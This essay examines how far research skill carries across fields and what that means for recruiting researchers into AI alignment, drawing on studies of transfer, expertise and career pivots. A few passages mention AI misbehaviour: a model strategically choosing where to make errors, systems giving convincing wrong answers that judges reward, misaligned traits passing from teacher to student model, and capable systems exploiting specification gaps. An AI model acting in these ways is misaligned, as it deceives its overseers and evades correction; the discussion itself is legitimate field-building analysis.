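# How far research skill transfers across fields, and what that means for building the field of AI alignment

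## Alignment research and the question of whom to recruit

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. The field is young and small, and many of its researchers first trained in something else, such as physics, pure mathematics, neuroscience or software engineering. Field-building organisations, which work to increase the number, quality or variety of people in a research field, therefore have to decide how much a record from elsewhere should count. Suppose a physicist with twenty good papers, who has never trained a language model, applies for the same place as an engineer who has trained them for two years and published nothing. Which of them will do more for alignment depends on how much research skill carries over to a new subject. Psychologists study this as transfer, the effect of learning or practice in one setting on performance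 in another. Transfer is near when the two settings share much of their content and far when they share little.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines alignment as the task of ensuring that AI systems "reliably do what humans want". This leaves open questions such as which humans, and what "want" means when people are confused or badly informed. Nobody can write human values down as a list of rules, so one common approach is to ask people many questions about which of two answers or actions is better, and to train the system on their replies. This works as long as people can tell good from bad. But a system with more knowledge than its judges may give wrong answers that sound right, and the judges then reward those answers by approving them.

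The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also funds research elsewhere, takes a slightly wider view. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and to stop such actions when a system does attempt them.

### Kinds of alignment work

The most common kind of alignment research is running experiments on language models. In one project from a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, researchers had a "teacher" model that favoured owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student also came to favour owls. Anthropic reports that the effect persisted after rigorous filtering of the numbers, but appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. The same effect could also pass on misaligned behaviour. A study like this requires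 little advanced mathematics, but it does require people who program well and can design controls that would reveal a mundane explanation, such as filtering the numbers and changing the base model.

Experimental teams divide this work. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) distinguished research leads, who add value mainly by choosing good projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying projects out quickly. He wrote that contributors need strong programming skills but only moderate knowledge of alignment. At the time, DeepMind told applicants for engineering posts that reproducing a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours would probably get them an interview. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer can apply for contributor roles without a background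 in machine learning, though one helps.

Mathematical theory produces theorems or new formal frameworks. Much of it concerns scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding good behaviour in systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Mathematicians can study whether, and for which questions, honest argument wins when both sides argue as well as possible. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for both formal guarantees and impossibility results about such schemes. Learning theorists work on a related problem, which UK AISI's *Learning Theory* illustrates with a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in another setting.

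Alignment changes some of the assumptions these mathematicians bring. A standard result in learning theory might guarantee that a trained system errs on at most a small fraction of cases, assuming that the errors are scattered at random. UK AISI's alignment team points out in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model could strategically choose where to make errors. Learning theorists therefore have the right tools for alignment, but their default assumption that errors are random may be badly wrong.

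Debate also depends on how real people judge, which no theorem can establish. Irving and Askell feared that debate would make biased judges more biased, even as it helped careful judges reach answers beyond their own knowledge. They proposed testing this with experiments in which people play every part, including those meant for AI systems. Such experiments require no machine learning, but they do require careful design, and Irving and Askell thought that most safety researchers lacked the background for it. They wanted experimental psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who had spent years studying how people reason.

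UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* cites human studies at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. Psychologists would recognise the open questions on UK AISI's list, which include whether confident raters' judgements should weigh more, whether it helps if raters talk to each other first, and how an auditor can stay alert enough to catch a rare bad action in a long stream of harmless ones.

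The last kind of work is conceptual and closer to philosophy. Researchers try to say what the problem is, what would count as solving it, and which assumptions a proposed solution needs. For example, Irving, by then chief scientist of UK AISI, described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what their makers specified and what they meant, so alignment resembles computer security and a single weakness can be fatal. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the task is to steer it near a good one, after which partial solutions add up. Irving did not know which world is ours. He borrowed the device from Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist who in 1995 set out five worlds that differ in which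 mathematical assumptions hold. Such a distinction can help experimenters decide what is worth finding out, though it proves nothing by itself. Rogers-Smith wanted theoretical researchers to have exceptionally good judgement because they seldom get corrective feedback from reality.

### How people enter, and how many there are

Fellowships pay newcomers to spend some months on a project under an experienced researcher. MATS is the largest technical fellowship, and PIBBSS looks for people from other disciplines. Anthropic gives its fellows mentors and about $15,000 a month for computing, and more than 35 percent of past fellows went on to work there full-time. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, relays estimates that selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10 percent of applicants and Anthropic's about 1.6 percent. Some of these programmes are open to complete newcomers.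 The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, for example, states that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety.

Grants suit established researchers who would rather keep their university posts. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs, received more than 800 applications in its first round and backed 60 projects in fields from mathematics to cognitive science.

Direct hiring is harder for an outsider. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others, which pushes organisations to hire only those who need little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. Academic references counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".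 This puts outsiders at a disadvantage unrelated to skill, because people at alignment organisations don't know how to interpret a letter from, say, an eminent chemist, even if it is accurate.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author made an educated guess for each organisation based on its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical figure had grown by about 21 percent a year, which would bring it to roughly 730 in 2026. It is probably low, because the method misses people who divide their time between safety and other research. One reader noticed that each revision also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count. A range of 600 to 1,200 technical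 researchers for 2025 seems fair.

Irving put the total effort so far at "a few thousand person-years", most of it in a handful of approaches. His estimate is consistent with the 2025 headcount, since a workforce that reached 604 after growing 21 percent a year would have put in about 3,500 person-years. In the same count, the organisations still active under the headings of theory and "agent foundations" (mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed systems are) had about twelve people between them. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, had about ten times as many. Some theorists surely work under other headings, but a single good mathematician could still be a noticeable addition to the theoretical work.

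### What research skill consists of

"Research skill" has several parts, and the case for recruiting someone from a distant field depends on which part is meant. The first is general ability, meaning how fast a person learns and how well they reason about unfamiliar things. Strictly speaking, this does not transfer, because nobody acquired it by doing physics, but a physics doctorate is still evidence of it. A programme might therefore be right to admit physicists even if nothing they learned in physics were useful, though in that case any equally demanding test would work as well.

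People mostly do learn method, such as how to design an experiment, prove a theorem or tell a real effect from noise. They also need knowledge of the subject, including the failed attempts that nobody wrote up. Newcomers to a field leave most of their subject knowledge behind and must learn the new field's. The practical question is how long this takes, and in some jobs it may not take long. Rogers-Smith quotes a view from Anthropic that long experience of writing code is the hard part and machine learning is "the easy bit", which the company can teach. But that view is about engineers, and software engineering is not a distant field.

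Judgement about which problems matter is the most disputed part of research skill. Researchers often call it taste, and the people MATS Research interviewed said it includes picking promising directions, scoping projects well and setting priorities without constant guidance. The MATS report describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. If taste is a general sense for good questions, a neuroscientist should have built it over ten years in the field and can bring it to alignment. If it is a store of experience with what has worked in one subject, the neuroscientist has to start again, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Rogers-Smith found the same uncertainty when he asked whether future alignment researchers should take a doctorate. People disagreed widely, and his impression was that they disagreed mostly about how well a doctorate trains taste and skills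 that are useful for alignment.

Working habits make up the rest: speed, persistence, clear writing, willingness to drop an unpromising project, and the ability to work without close supervision. These seem to transfer easily, but they may depend on surroundings more than people realise. Someone who worked independently in a laboratory with established methods and good technicians may struggle in a field that has not yet agreed on its methods.

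The relative importance of these parts is changing as AI systems take over more of the execution. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI systems, while junior engineers often accept it. They expected organisations to want fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgement within two to five years. If they are right, alignment research will come to depend most on judgement, the part of research skill whose transfer across fields is least certain.

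### Distance and the marginal place

A distant researcher is a trained researcher whose earlier field shares few methods, facts or venues with alignment research. Adjacent experience is research or engineering experience in a field that has much in common with the alignment work in question, such as machine learning for experiments on language models. Distance and adjacency are matters of degree, and they depend as much on the job as on the person.

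A topologist, a mathematician who studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, has little preparation for building model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. People who build them write tasks, run a model on them many times and check that the score measures what it appears to measure. A topologist can, however, follow much of singular learning theory early on. Many different settings of a neural network's internal numbers can produce the same behaviour, and together those settings form complicated shapes with creases and crossings. The theory uses the geometry of these shapes to explain how the network learns. An experimental psychologist would find the design of evaluations familiar but would have much to learn before following the geometry.

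Researchers can also share methods with alignment without knowing its facts or its venues. The same psychologist has methods suited to a study of human judges in debate, but may know nothing about AI systems and have met nobody who works on them. Some of this distance comes from how people state the problems. Irving urged alignment researchers to write their problems down clearly in the language of each discipline they hope to attract, and to say what each formal version leaves out. UK AISI arranged its own agenda by discipline for this purpose. A well-stated problem can let a complexity theorist contribute without learning anything about language models, but someone who understands both the stated problem and the real one has to judge whether a solution to the first helps with the second.

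Because programmes reject most applicants, a policy towards researchers from distant fields matters for applicants near the cutoff. A programme undervalues distant researchers if the best one it rejects would have contributed more than the weakest other applicant it admits. It overvalues them if the best other applicant it rejects would have contributed more than the weakest distant researcher it admits. These contributions should be judged by what a well-informed selector could expect beforehand, because a few of the hundreds of rejected applicants will do well by luck under any policy. The estimate should also subtract what is lost by admitting someone, including the time a newcomer needs before contributing at full strength and the hours that scarce senior people spend teaching.

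A famous success doesn't show whether a programme admits too many or too few people from a field. Suppose a programme with ten places admits eight engineers and two physicists, and one of the physicists makes a well-known discovery. If the other physicist had an expected contribution of 10, on some scale, and the best rejected engineer had one of 25, the programme overvalued physicists and should have admitted one physicist and nine engineers. But if the second physicist's expected contribution was 40, a rejected third physicist's was 35, and the weakest admitted engineer's was 25, the programme undervalued physicists. The discovery is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Likewise, a famous failure, such as a physicist spending two years on an irrelevant theorem, reveals little about how much the next physicist would contribute.

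Single cases do carry some weight when contributions are very unequal, because much of a person's expected value then lies in a small chance of a large contribution. Irving argues for recruiting widely on this basis. He reasons that people have approached alignment from few angles, so a new angle may be more likely to transform it than it would a mature field. His precedents come from theoretical computer science and include public-key cryptography, which grew from a few core ideas, and the PCP theorem, a result about how little of a proof one needs to read to check it. They are good evidence that one idea can change what a field can do, but weaker evidence about where such ideas come from, since the PCP theorem was proved by complexity theorists working in their own field. Irving accepts that recruiting widely may produce no such success. A programme that follows him should expect many of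 its recruits from distant fields to achieve little, and it would need to admit a great many of them before it could tell from results whether the rare successes came often enough.

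## Which parts of expertise carry over in experiments

Psychologists have tested transfer directly since 1901. They train people on one task and measure them on another, or they give experts a problem from outside their field and compare them with specialists. Researchers can use these experiments to measure the parts of research skill separately, which they can't do with a list of publications. Most of the participants were students and most of the tasks were short, so the results are weak evidence about whole careers and better evidence about which skills a person still has on the first day in a new field.

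### Near and far transfer

Two settings can differ in several ways at once, so a single scale from "near" to "far" can't fully describe the distance between them. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) lists nine dimensions of transfer. Three describe what a person carries over: the kind of skill (a fixed routine or a general principle), the kind of improvement the experimenter looks for (such as speed or accuracy), and the demands on memory (whether the person only has to carry out the skill, or must also recall it and recognise that it fits). The other six, which describe the change of setting, are the subject, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity, whether the person works alone or with others, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

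A neuroscientist who joins an interpretability team changes subject, building and colleagues, but still does research. A pupil who learns a formula on Monday and meets it in disguised form in the same classroom on Tuesday changes almost nothing except the subject. Psychologists have called both far transfer. Barnett and Ceci think that grouping such different cases together is why a century of argument over whether far transfer occurs made so little progress, and they consider it misguided to give a single average for its size.

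Someone choosing researchers cares whether a recruit will recall a general principle without prompting, years after learning it, in a new subject and among new colleagues. Few experiments come close to testing all of these conditions at once.

### What learners carry over

Schools long defended Latin and mathematics on the theory that studying them improved a pupil's reasoning about everything else. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether practice spread in this way by training people on small tasks. A subject might practise marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, and take word-marking tests before and after the training. The gains mostly did not carry over to other tasks. In the first paper of the series, which used six subjects, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) concluded that practice spread only where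 two tasks shared identical elements, and that getting better at one task could even make a person worse at a similar one.

The idea of identical elements still gives a sensible first guess about a change of career, which is that about as much will transfer as the old job and the new one have in common. But marking letters doesn't involve any principle that a person could apply elsewhere, so these experiments couldn't show whether principles transfer.

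*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a problem that does have an underlying principle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they meet there. Before seeing this problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are full of mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down many roads at once.

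Of 47 students who had the story in front of them and a hint that it might help, 76 percent proposed the converging rays, in full or in part. Among 50 students who had read no story, 8 percent did. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a study of recall, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Twelve of them were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 found the solution. Another 15 got the same instructions without that sentence, and three found it. Two of those three gave incomplete versions and said they hadn't considered the stories. The two groups had remembered the fortress story equally well.

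How many students solve the problem without a hint depends on the set-up. When students memorised only the fortress story, 41 percent solved the problem unprompted and another 35 percent did so after the hint. Pedone (2001) reports that, across these experiments and a 1983 follow-up, roughly 10 percent solved it with no story, 30 percent with one, and a further 50 percent once the experimenter mentioned that the story was relevant. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

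So most of these students remembered the idea and could use it, but didn't notice that it applied. This is a problem for newcomers to a field, whose useful knowledge is scattered over ten years of work with nothing to mark the relevant part. People already in the field can help. UK AISI, for example, writes alignment problems in the language of each discipline. This works much like the sentence in the instructions, because it helps a complexity theorist see which part of her knowledge to search.

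Experiments in which students work from a booklet may be a poor guide to how experts transfer knowledge. According to *Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early work led psychologists to conclude that people often fail to recall a relevant earlier case, and that surface features remind them of old cases more readily than deep structure does. It adds that later researchers disputed these claims. The chapter *Acquiring Expertise in Science* cites evidence that experts can transfer knowledge from their own subject better than novices, at least on simple problems. That would make sense, because experts tend to remember problems by their structure, which two distant fields might share.

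How a person first learned a method also matters. In *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, Bassok and Holyoak (1989) chose two school topics that use the same mathematics. In algebra, pupils study sequences that rise by a constant amount, such as an allowance that starts at 50 cents a week and goes up by 25 cents every birthday. In physics, they study objects whose speed rises by a constant amount, such as a train that gains 5 metres per second every second. If the first value is *a*, the increase is *d* and there are *n* values, the last value is *a* + (*n* − 1)*d* in both cases. Textbooks and teachers seldom mention the connection.

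The twelve pupils were able, about fourteen years old, and new to both topics. Six learned the algebra and six the physics until they could solve every test problem. The next day, each group tried problems from the other topic. The algebra group used their new method on 13 of 18 physics problems and gave no sign of finding them unfamiliar. The physics group used theirs on only 2 of 18 algebra problems. The same girl did so both times, working out the correspondence between the topics aloud and with some doubt ("maybe it will work").

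Bassok and Holyoak tested whether the trouble in the first experiment arose because motion problems are harder to learn from. Among 22 university students in a basic algebra course, those who learned the algebra with only motion problems as examples carried the method over to problems about money or people 85 percent of the time. The trouble therefore came from learning the equations as physics, where the symbols stood for speed and time and the rule for when to use the equations mentioned moving bodies.

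The physics group still got as many of the unfamiliar problems right as the algebra group did, 94 percent in each case. They used general methods they already had, such as adding the increase repeatedly, which took longer on the longer problems, nearly four minutes each against about two for the algebra group. A study that counted only right answers would have found no difference in transfer. This is fairly encouraging for recruiters, since a capable person who doesn't transfer the best method may still solve the problem more slowly with an ordinary one. But these were math problems, and in research the slower method may take years or may not exist.

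These pupils had known their equations for only a day, so the experiment can't show that mathematicians will carry their methods further than physicists. A physicist who has used the same mathematics on fluids, magnets and stars probably understands it as abstractly as any mathematician. A selector might reasonably ask whether an applicant has already used a method on more than one kind of problem.

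### What a doctorate teaches

School pupils are very different from trained researchers. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. It compared first-year students with third-year students, and also retested a group of first-years two years later. The second comparison is more convincing because it uses the same people.

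The test mixed scientific problems with everyday ones. In one, somebody claims that bald eagles are recovering because an annual bird watch recorded 35 percent more sightings. A good answer is to ask whether sightings of other birds rose too, which would suggest that more people had gone out to look. In another, a student must choose between two colleges. His friends at the first are happy and his friends at the second are not, but he preferred the second on a one-day visit. A good answer is to give more weight to the friends, who have a much larger sample of college life.

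Over two years the psychology students improved dramatically on questions of this kind and the medical students improved substantially, while the law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. The students who stayed for the second test had started at about the same level in all four fields, so the difference appeared after admission. Practice at the test can't explain it, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, six weeks apart, did no better the second time.

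The test also covered conditional logic. In a typical question, the test-taker works out which records they must check to find out whether anyone has broken a rule of the form "if p, then q". On these questions the law, medical and psychology students all improved and the chemists again did not, though the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

Lehman and colleagues explain the pattern by what each subject makes its students practise. Psychologists and doctors study causes that only sometimes produce their effects, so they need control groups, adequate samples and checks on whether volunteers differ from other people. Chemists more often work with causes that produce the same result every time, so they can manage without most of these precautions. Lawyers work with permissions and obligations, which have the form of a conditional (if-then) statement.

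The chemistry result is the weakest because it rests on 18 people. Of the 31 who took the first test, the other 13 had left the programme. In a partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles, the psychology students gained less than those at Michigan. All of that difference arose because UCLA had a larger share of students in areas such as physiological and experimental psychology, whose scores barely rose. It is also unclear what the successful students had learned. Many of the questions were about people, and a psychologist may know the usual confounds in studies of people without being any quicker to spot one in, say, the training of a neural network.

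Still, this is good evidence that people can apply research methods well outside the subject in which they learned them, and that different doctorates teach different methods. "Trained scientist" is therefore too broad a category to use when choosing researchers. A team worried about confounds in its model evaluations may benefit more from a social psychologist than from someone in a subject that seems harder and more technical.

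Many companies and schools have hoped to raise general ability with training in memory, music, chess or video games. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses of such programmes. People got better at tasks close to the ones they had practised, but the effects on distant abilities, such as general reasoning, were small, and fell to about zero once the analysis allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures. These programmes, like Thorndike's letter-marking, try to strengthen a mental ability by exercising it. The psychology doctorate instead taught rules that people could state and apply, and those did transfer, so the pooled result isn't evidence against the transfer of method. It does make it less likely that ten years of physics leaves someone cleverer in general, although a programme of a few weeks is a weak test of what ten years might do.

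### Experts outside their own field

Psychologists' standard picture of expertise comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace far more of the pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game. Nearly all of this advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random, because the master had an ordinary memory and relied on an enormous stock of familiar patterns.

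Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, doubt that research expertise depends on recognition as much as chess expertise does. Chess players succeed largely by recognising situations they have met before, but scientists by definition work on problems that nobody has solved. If research expertise did depend on recognition to the same degree, a scientist who changed field would leave almost all of it behind. Three experiments tested this by giving established researchers a problem from outside their own subject.

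The earliest experiment includes the outsiders furthest from the field. As Schunn and Anderson recount it, Voss and colleagues in 1983 told people to imagine being the Soviet minister of agriculture and having to raise harvests after several poor years. Some participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union. The others were political scientists with a different specialism, such as Latin America, members of a chemistry department, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

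Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what kind of problem they had, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and listed many concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists backed up their solutions with long chains of argument. The Latin America specialists kept their way of approaching the problem but could not argue for their solutions at the same length. The chemists kept neither skill and did no better than the undergraduates.

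This is the bleakest result for distant researchers, but I would be wrong to call it a test of research skill.

Raising harvests is a policy problem, and nobody could run an experiment or look anything up. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the right habits but lacked the facts they needed to apply them; it is hard, for example, to break a problem into parts without knowing what the parts are.

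Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, chose a task closer to research. Participants had to design a study for a manufacturer that wanted to know what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. The participants were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists from other areas, graduate students and undergraduates. The psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists. They made sure they understood the question, picked a general type of experiment, then filled in the details. They also ran through the procedure in their heads to look for problems. Specialists who rated the designs nevertheless judged those by psychologists from other areas considerably worse than those by the psychologists who studied the senses. The designs were logical, but many would have failed for practical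 reasons that someone who had run taste experiments would know.

Schunn and Anderson went further by letting participants see results. Their participants were four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who did not, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists were similarly senior, averaging about 40 journal papers each, but the memory researchers had published around 20 pieces on memory and the others one or two. Everyone had up to 40 minutes to explain why people remember things better when they spread their studying over time.

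The participants had to choose between two theories of why spaced study improves memory. The first says that a memory is tied to the surroundings and mood in which a person formed it, so spaced study ties it to more varied situations and makes it more likely that one of them will resemble the test. The second says that the mind estimates how long it will need an item from the gaps between encounters, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long. The participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, including the number of repetitions, the gap between them, the delay before the test and the type of test. They predicted the scores, saw simulated ones, and tried again. The simulated results ruled out the first theory and roughly matched the second.

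| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking basic rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Average accuracy in reading the effect of single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
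| Ran an experiment with all scores near the top or the bottom | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The outsiders matched the specialists on general method. They designed experiments to test the theories, chose sensible values, and could tell a real interaction between two variables from noise. Many undergraduates did none of this reliably. Ability doesn't seem to explain the gap, because undergraduates with high maths scores did only slightly better than the rest across all the general skills taken together.

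The outsiders fell short where the task required knowledge of memory. Most didn't think to vary the type of test, although memory researchers know that many effects depend on it. They often chose gaps and delays too far apart to test the second theory properly. Their experiments were also simpler, so they needed more of them. Good method led the outsiders to well-made experiments more reliably than to the right answer. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was false, but far fewer of the other participants did.

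The two groups of psychologists had four and six members, and the 17 percent in the table is one person, so finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that none exists. The gap between psychologists and undergraduates is much better established. So is the overall pattern, since Schraagen found the same combination of sound procedure and inferior content with a different problem.

The bigger worry is that most of the experts in these studies came from nearby fields. Schunn and Anderson point out that cognitive and social psychologists go to different conferences, publish in different journals, and have different theories and many different methods. But they also share their statistics and much of their early education, so their fields are close by the standards of alignment recruitment. Moving between them is more like a computer-vision researcher taking up language models than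 a chemist doing so. The only really distant experts in the three studies were Voss's chemists, who showed no advantage. This could mean that skill with methods transfers less well between more distant fields, or that the task was unsuitable. We can't tell which from three small studies, and a fourth with chemists designing memory experiments would have been very useful.

The experiments also left out research taste, the part of research skill that people disagree about most. The experimenters gave participants in the memory study their question, both theories and all six variables. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge that they did not test how people develop research questions or propose theories. So the finding that method carries over to a nearby field does not extend to taste, and a programme that recruits a researcher from a distant field for her judgement about which problems matter goes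 beyond this evidence.

### When expertise gets in the way

Specialists produced the best work in all three studies. Advocates of outsiders often reply that on some problems specialists' knowledge is the obstacle, because it keeps leading them to an approach that doesn't work.

Expertise can make a problem harder to solve. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports three experiments with a word puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with three others. The idea is that experts may search only the possibilities that their subject brings to mind, and get stuck if the answer lies elsewhere. A baseball fan who sees the word "plate" thinks of "home", and may take a long time to think of "glass".

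Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same thing in strong chess players in 2008. They set up positions with two winning lines, a well-known one and a shorter, less familiar one. Many good players found the well-known line but missed the shorter one, which they could find easily when the well-known line was not available. The players said they were looking for something better, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. The effect weakened as skill rose, and the very best players largely escaped it, which complicates using chess as an argument against experts.

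Inexperienced people get stuck on familiar ideas too. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students who had read the fortress story proposed fewer solutions of other kinds than students who had read no story. When students had to solve the general's problem themselves, many suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Of those who did, 42 percent later suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 14 percent of the others. This doesn't work, because the healthy tissue on the way receives just as much radiation as the tumour. They had carried over an idea from the first problem without checking whether it suited the second.

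A newcomer from another field runs this risk, because people bring the fixed ideas of their old field with them. A learning theorist who assumes that a model's errors are random, for example, is using a solution whose conditions no longer hold. But an outsider can make different mistakes from the ones insiders make, which is of some use to a group even if each member is as stubborn as before.

Some evidence suggests that learning a field's concepts makes it harder to see where methods from other fields apply. In a third experiment by Bassok and Holyoak, 32 pupils learned the algebra of rising sequences and were then given the physics problems. Those who had first read five pages about speed and acceleration, with no formulas, used the algebra on 35 percent of the problems. Pupils who had read a general introduction to physics, or only a short paragraph about the problems, used it on 59 percent.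 The pages on speed and acceleration had given pupils reasons to think that motion was special. A new recruit might therefore do well to write down how the problems look from her old field before she learns how everyone else describes them. However, the groups again did not differ reliably in how many answers they got right.

Erik Dane brought this kind of evidence together in 2010 under the name "cognitive entrenchment", meaning an expert's very stable understanding of a field and how its parts fit together. He argued that entrenchment makes it harder for experts to adapt or come up with new ideas, but that it isn't inevitable. He expected experts to stay flexible if their field keeps changing or if they spend part of their attention outside it. His theory is built on other people's findings, and it only partly supports the case for outsiders, because a specialist who also follows another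 subject would be as flexible as a newcomer and would know more about the field.

### Speed of learning

Every experiment with experts described above covered only their first hour or so with a problem, and they had no colleagues or library to consult. Over a fellowship of months or a career of decades, how quickly outsiders catch up matters more than whether they start behind. In a later study of experts using scientific simulations outside their field, Dinsmore and colleagues ask whether such people are "intelligent novices" who can draw on what they know or whether they lose their advantage. They describe this as still poorly understood.

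In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that research on transfer should measure how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new when they have help, which they called preparation for future learning. Most studies had instead tested whether people could solve a new problem alone, using only what they already knew. By Bransford and Schwartz's standard, someone can fail that test and still have gained a great deal from past experience.

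One of their experiments shows how the two measures can give different results. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from psychology experiments and then heard a lecture explaining the ideas. Others read and summarised a text on the same subject before the lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. When all three groups later had to predict the results of a new experiment, the first did much better than the other two. Analysing the data seemed nearly useless by itself, because its benefit was in helping students learn more from the lecture.

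*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter on preparing people to learn for themselves, reports that some psychologists find hardly any transfer while others see it everywhere. Part of that disagreement disappears if the first group is measuring how well people perform unaided and the second how well they learn. Measuring learning does not prove that transfer is common, but it is a fairer test for researchers from distant fields, though they might fail it too.

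Which of two applicants looks stronger can depend on the period over which a selector compares them. Suppose an engineer with adjacent experience contributes 60 units a month from the start. A neuroscientist contributes 20 in her first month and 10 more each month after that, until she levels off at 80 in the seventh. After three months she has contributed 90 units and the engineer 180. Her total overtakes the engineer's during the eleventh month, and after two years she is ahead by 1,710 to 1,440. But if she levels off at 60, her total never catches up. The decision therefore also depends on how long she takes to reach her full output and how high that output is.

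The experiments on experts measured neither of these. They do give some reason to expect a short ramp-up when a recruit already has the right methods and mainly lacks practical facts, as Schraagen's psychologists did. A colleague who had run taste experiments could have pointed out many of the flaws in their designs in an afternoon. Someone who also has to learn the methods will need longer, and none of these studies tested whether a scientist with twenty years of success in another field learns them faster than a bright graduate student. Experience might help, because an established researcher knows how to find the important papers, whom to ask and when an explanation doesn't make sense. Or it might mostly add habits to unlearn. An experiment could test this by having senior outsiders and new graduates study the same unfamiliar field with the same teachers for six months, and measuring their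 work every few weeks. Publication records cover longer periods and real careers. They show a "pivot penalty", meaning that the impact of scientists' work falls as they move further from what they did before, but they can't show how much of that fall comes from slow learning.

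## What happens to scientists' work when they change subject

Using publication records, Hill, Yin and colleagues found that a paper's impact falls steadily the further it is from its authors' earlier work (*The Pivot Penalty in Research*, *Nature*, 2025). The drop is large and appears in nearly every field. Of all the studies, this one is the strongest evidence against recruiting from distant fields. But it mainly describes the first papers after a move, and it compares them with the work of established researchers. A recruiter cares about the years that follow, and the only alternative may be a beginner.

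### How far a paper lies from earlier work

A paper's references give a rough picture of the knowledge it draws on. Hill and colleagues counted how often a new paper cites each journal, made the same count for everything its author had published in the previous three years, and measured how different the two lists are. If *N* is the new list and *E* the earlier one,

pivot size = 1 − (*N* · *E*) / (|*N*| × |*E*|).

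*N* · *E* is the sum, across all journals, of the products of the two lists' entries. |*N*| and |*E*| are the lengths of the lists, each the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction, called cosine similarity, is 1 when both lists contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when they share no journals. Pivot size therefore runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are only three journals, one each for physics, statistics and machine learning. A physicist took 60 percent of her earlier references from the physics journal and 40 percent from the statistics journal. In her new paper, 20 percent come from the physics journal and 80 percent from the machine learning journal. Only the physics journal appears in both sets of references, so the products of her old and new shares add up to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The vectors of old and new shares have lengths of about 0.72 and 0.82.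 Dividing 0.12 by the product of these lengths gives about 0.20, so her pivot size is about 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

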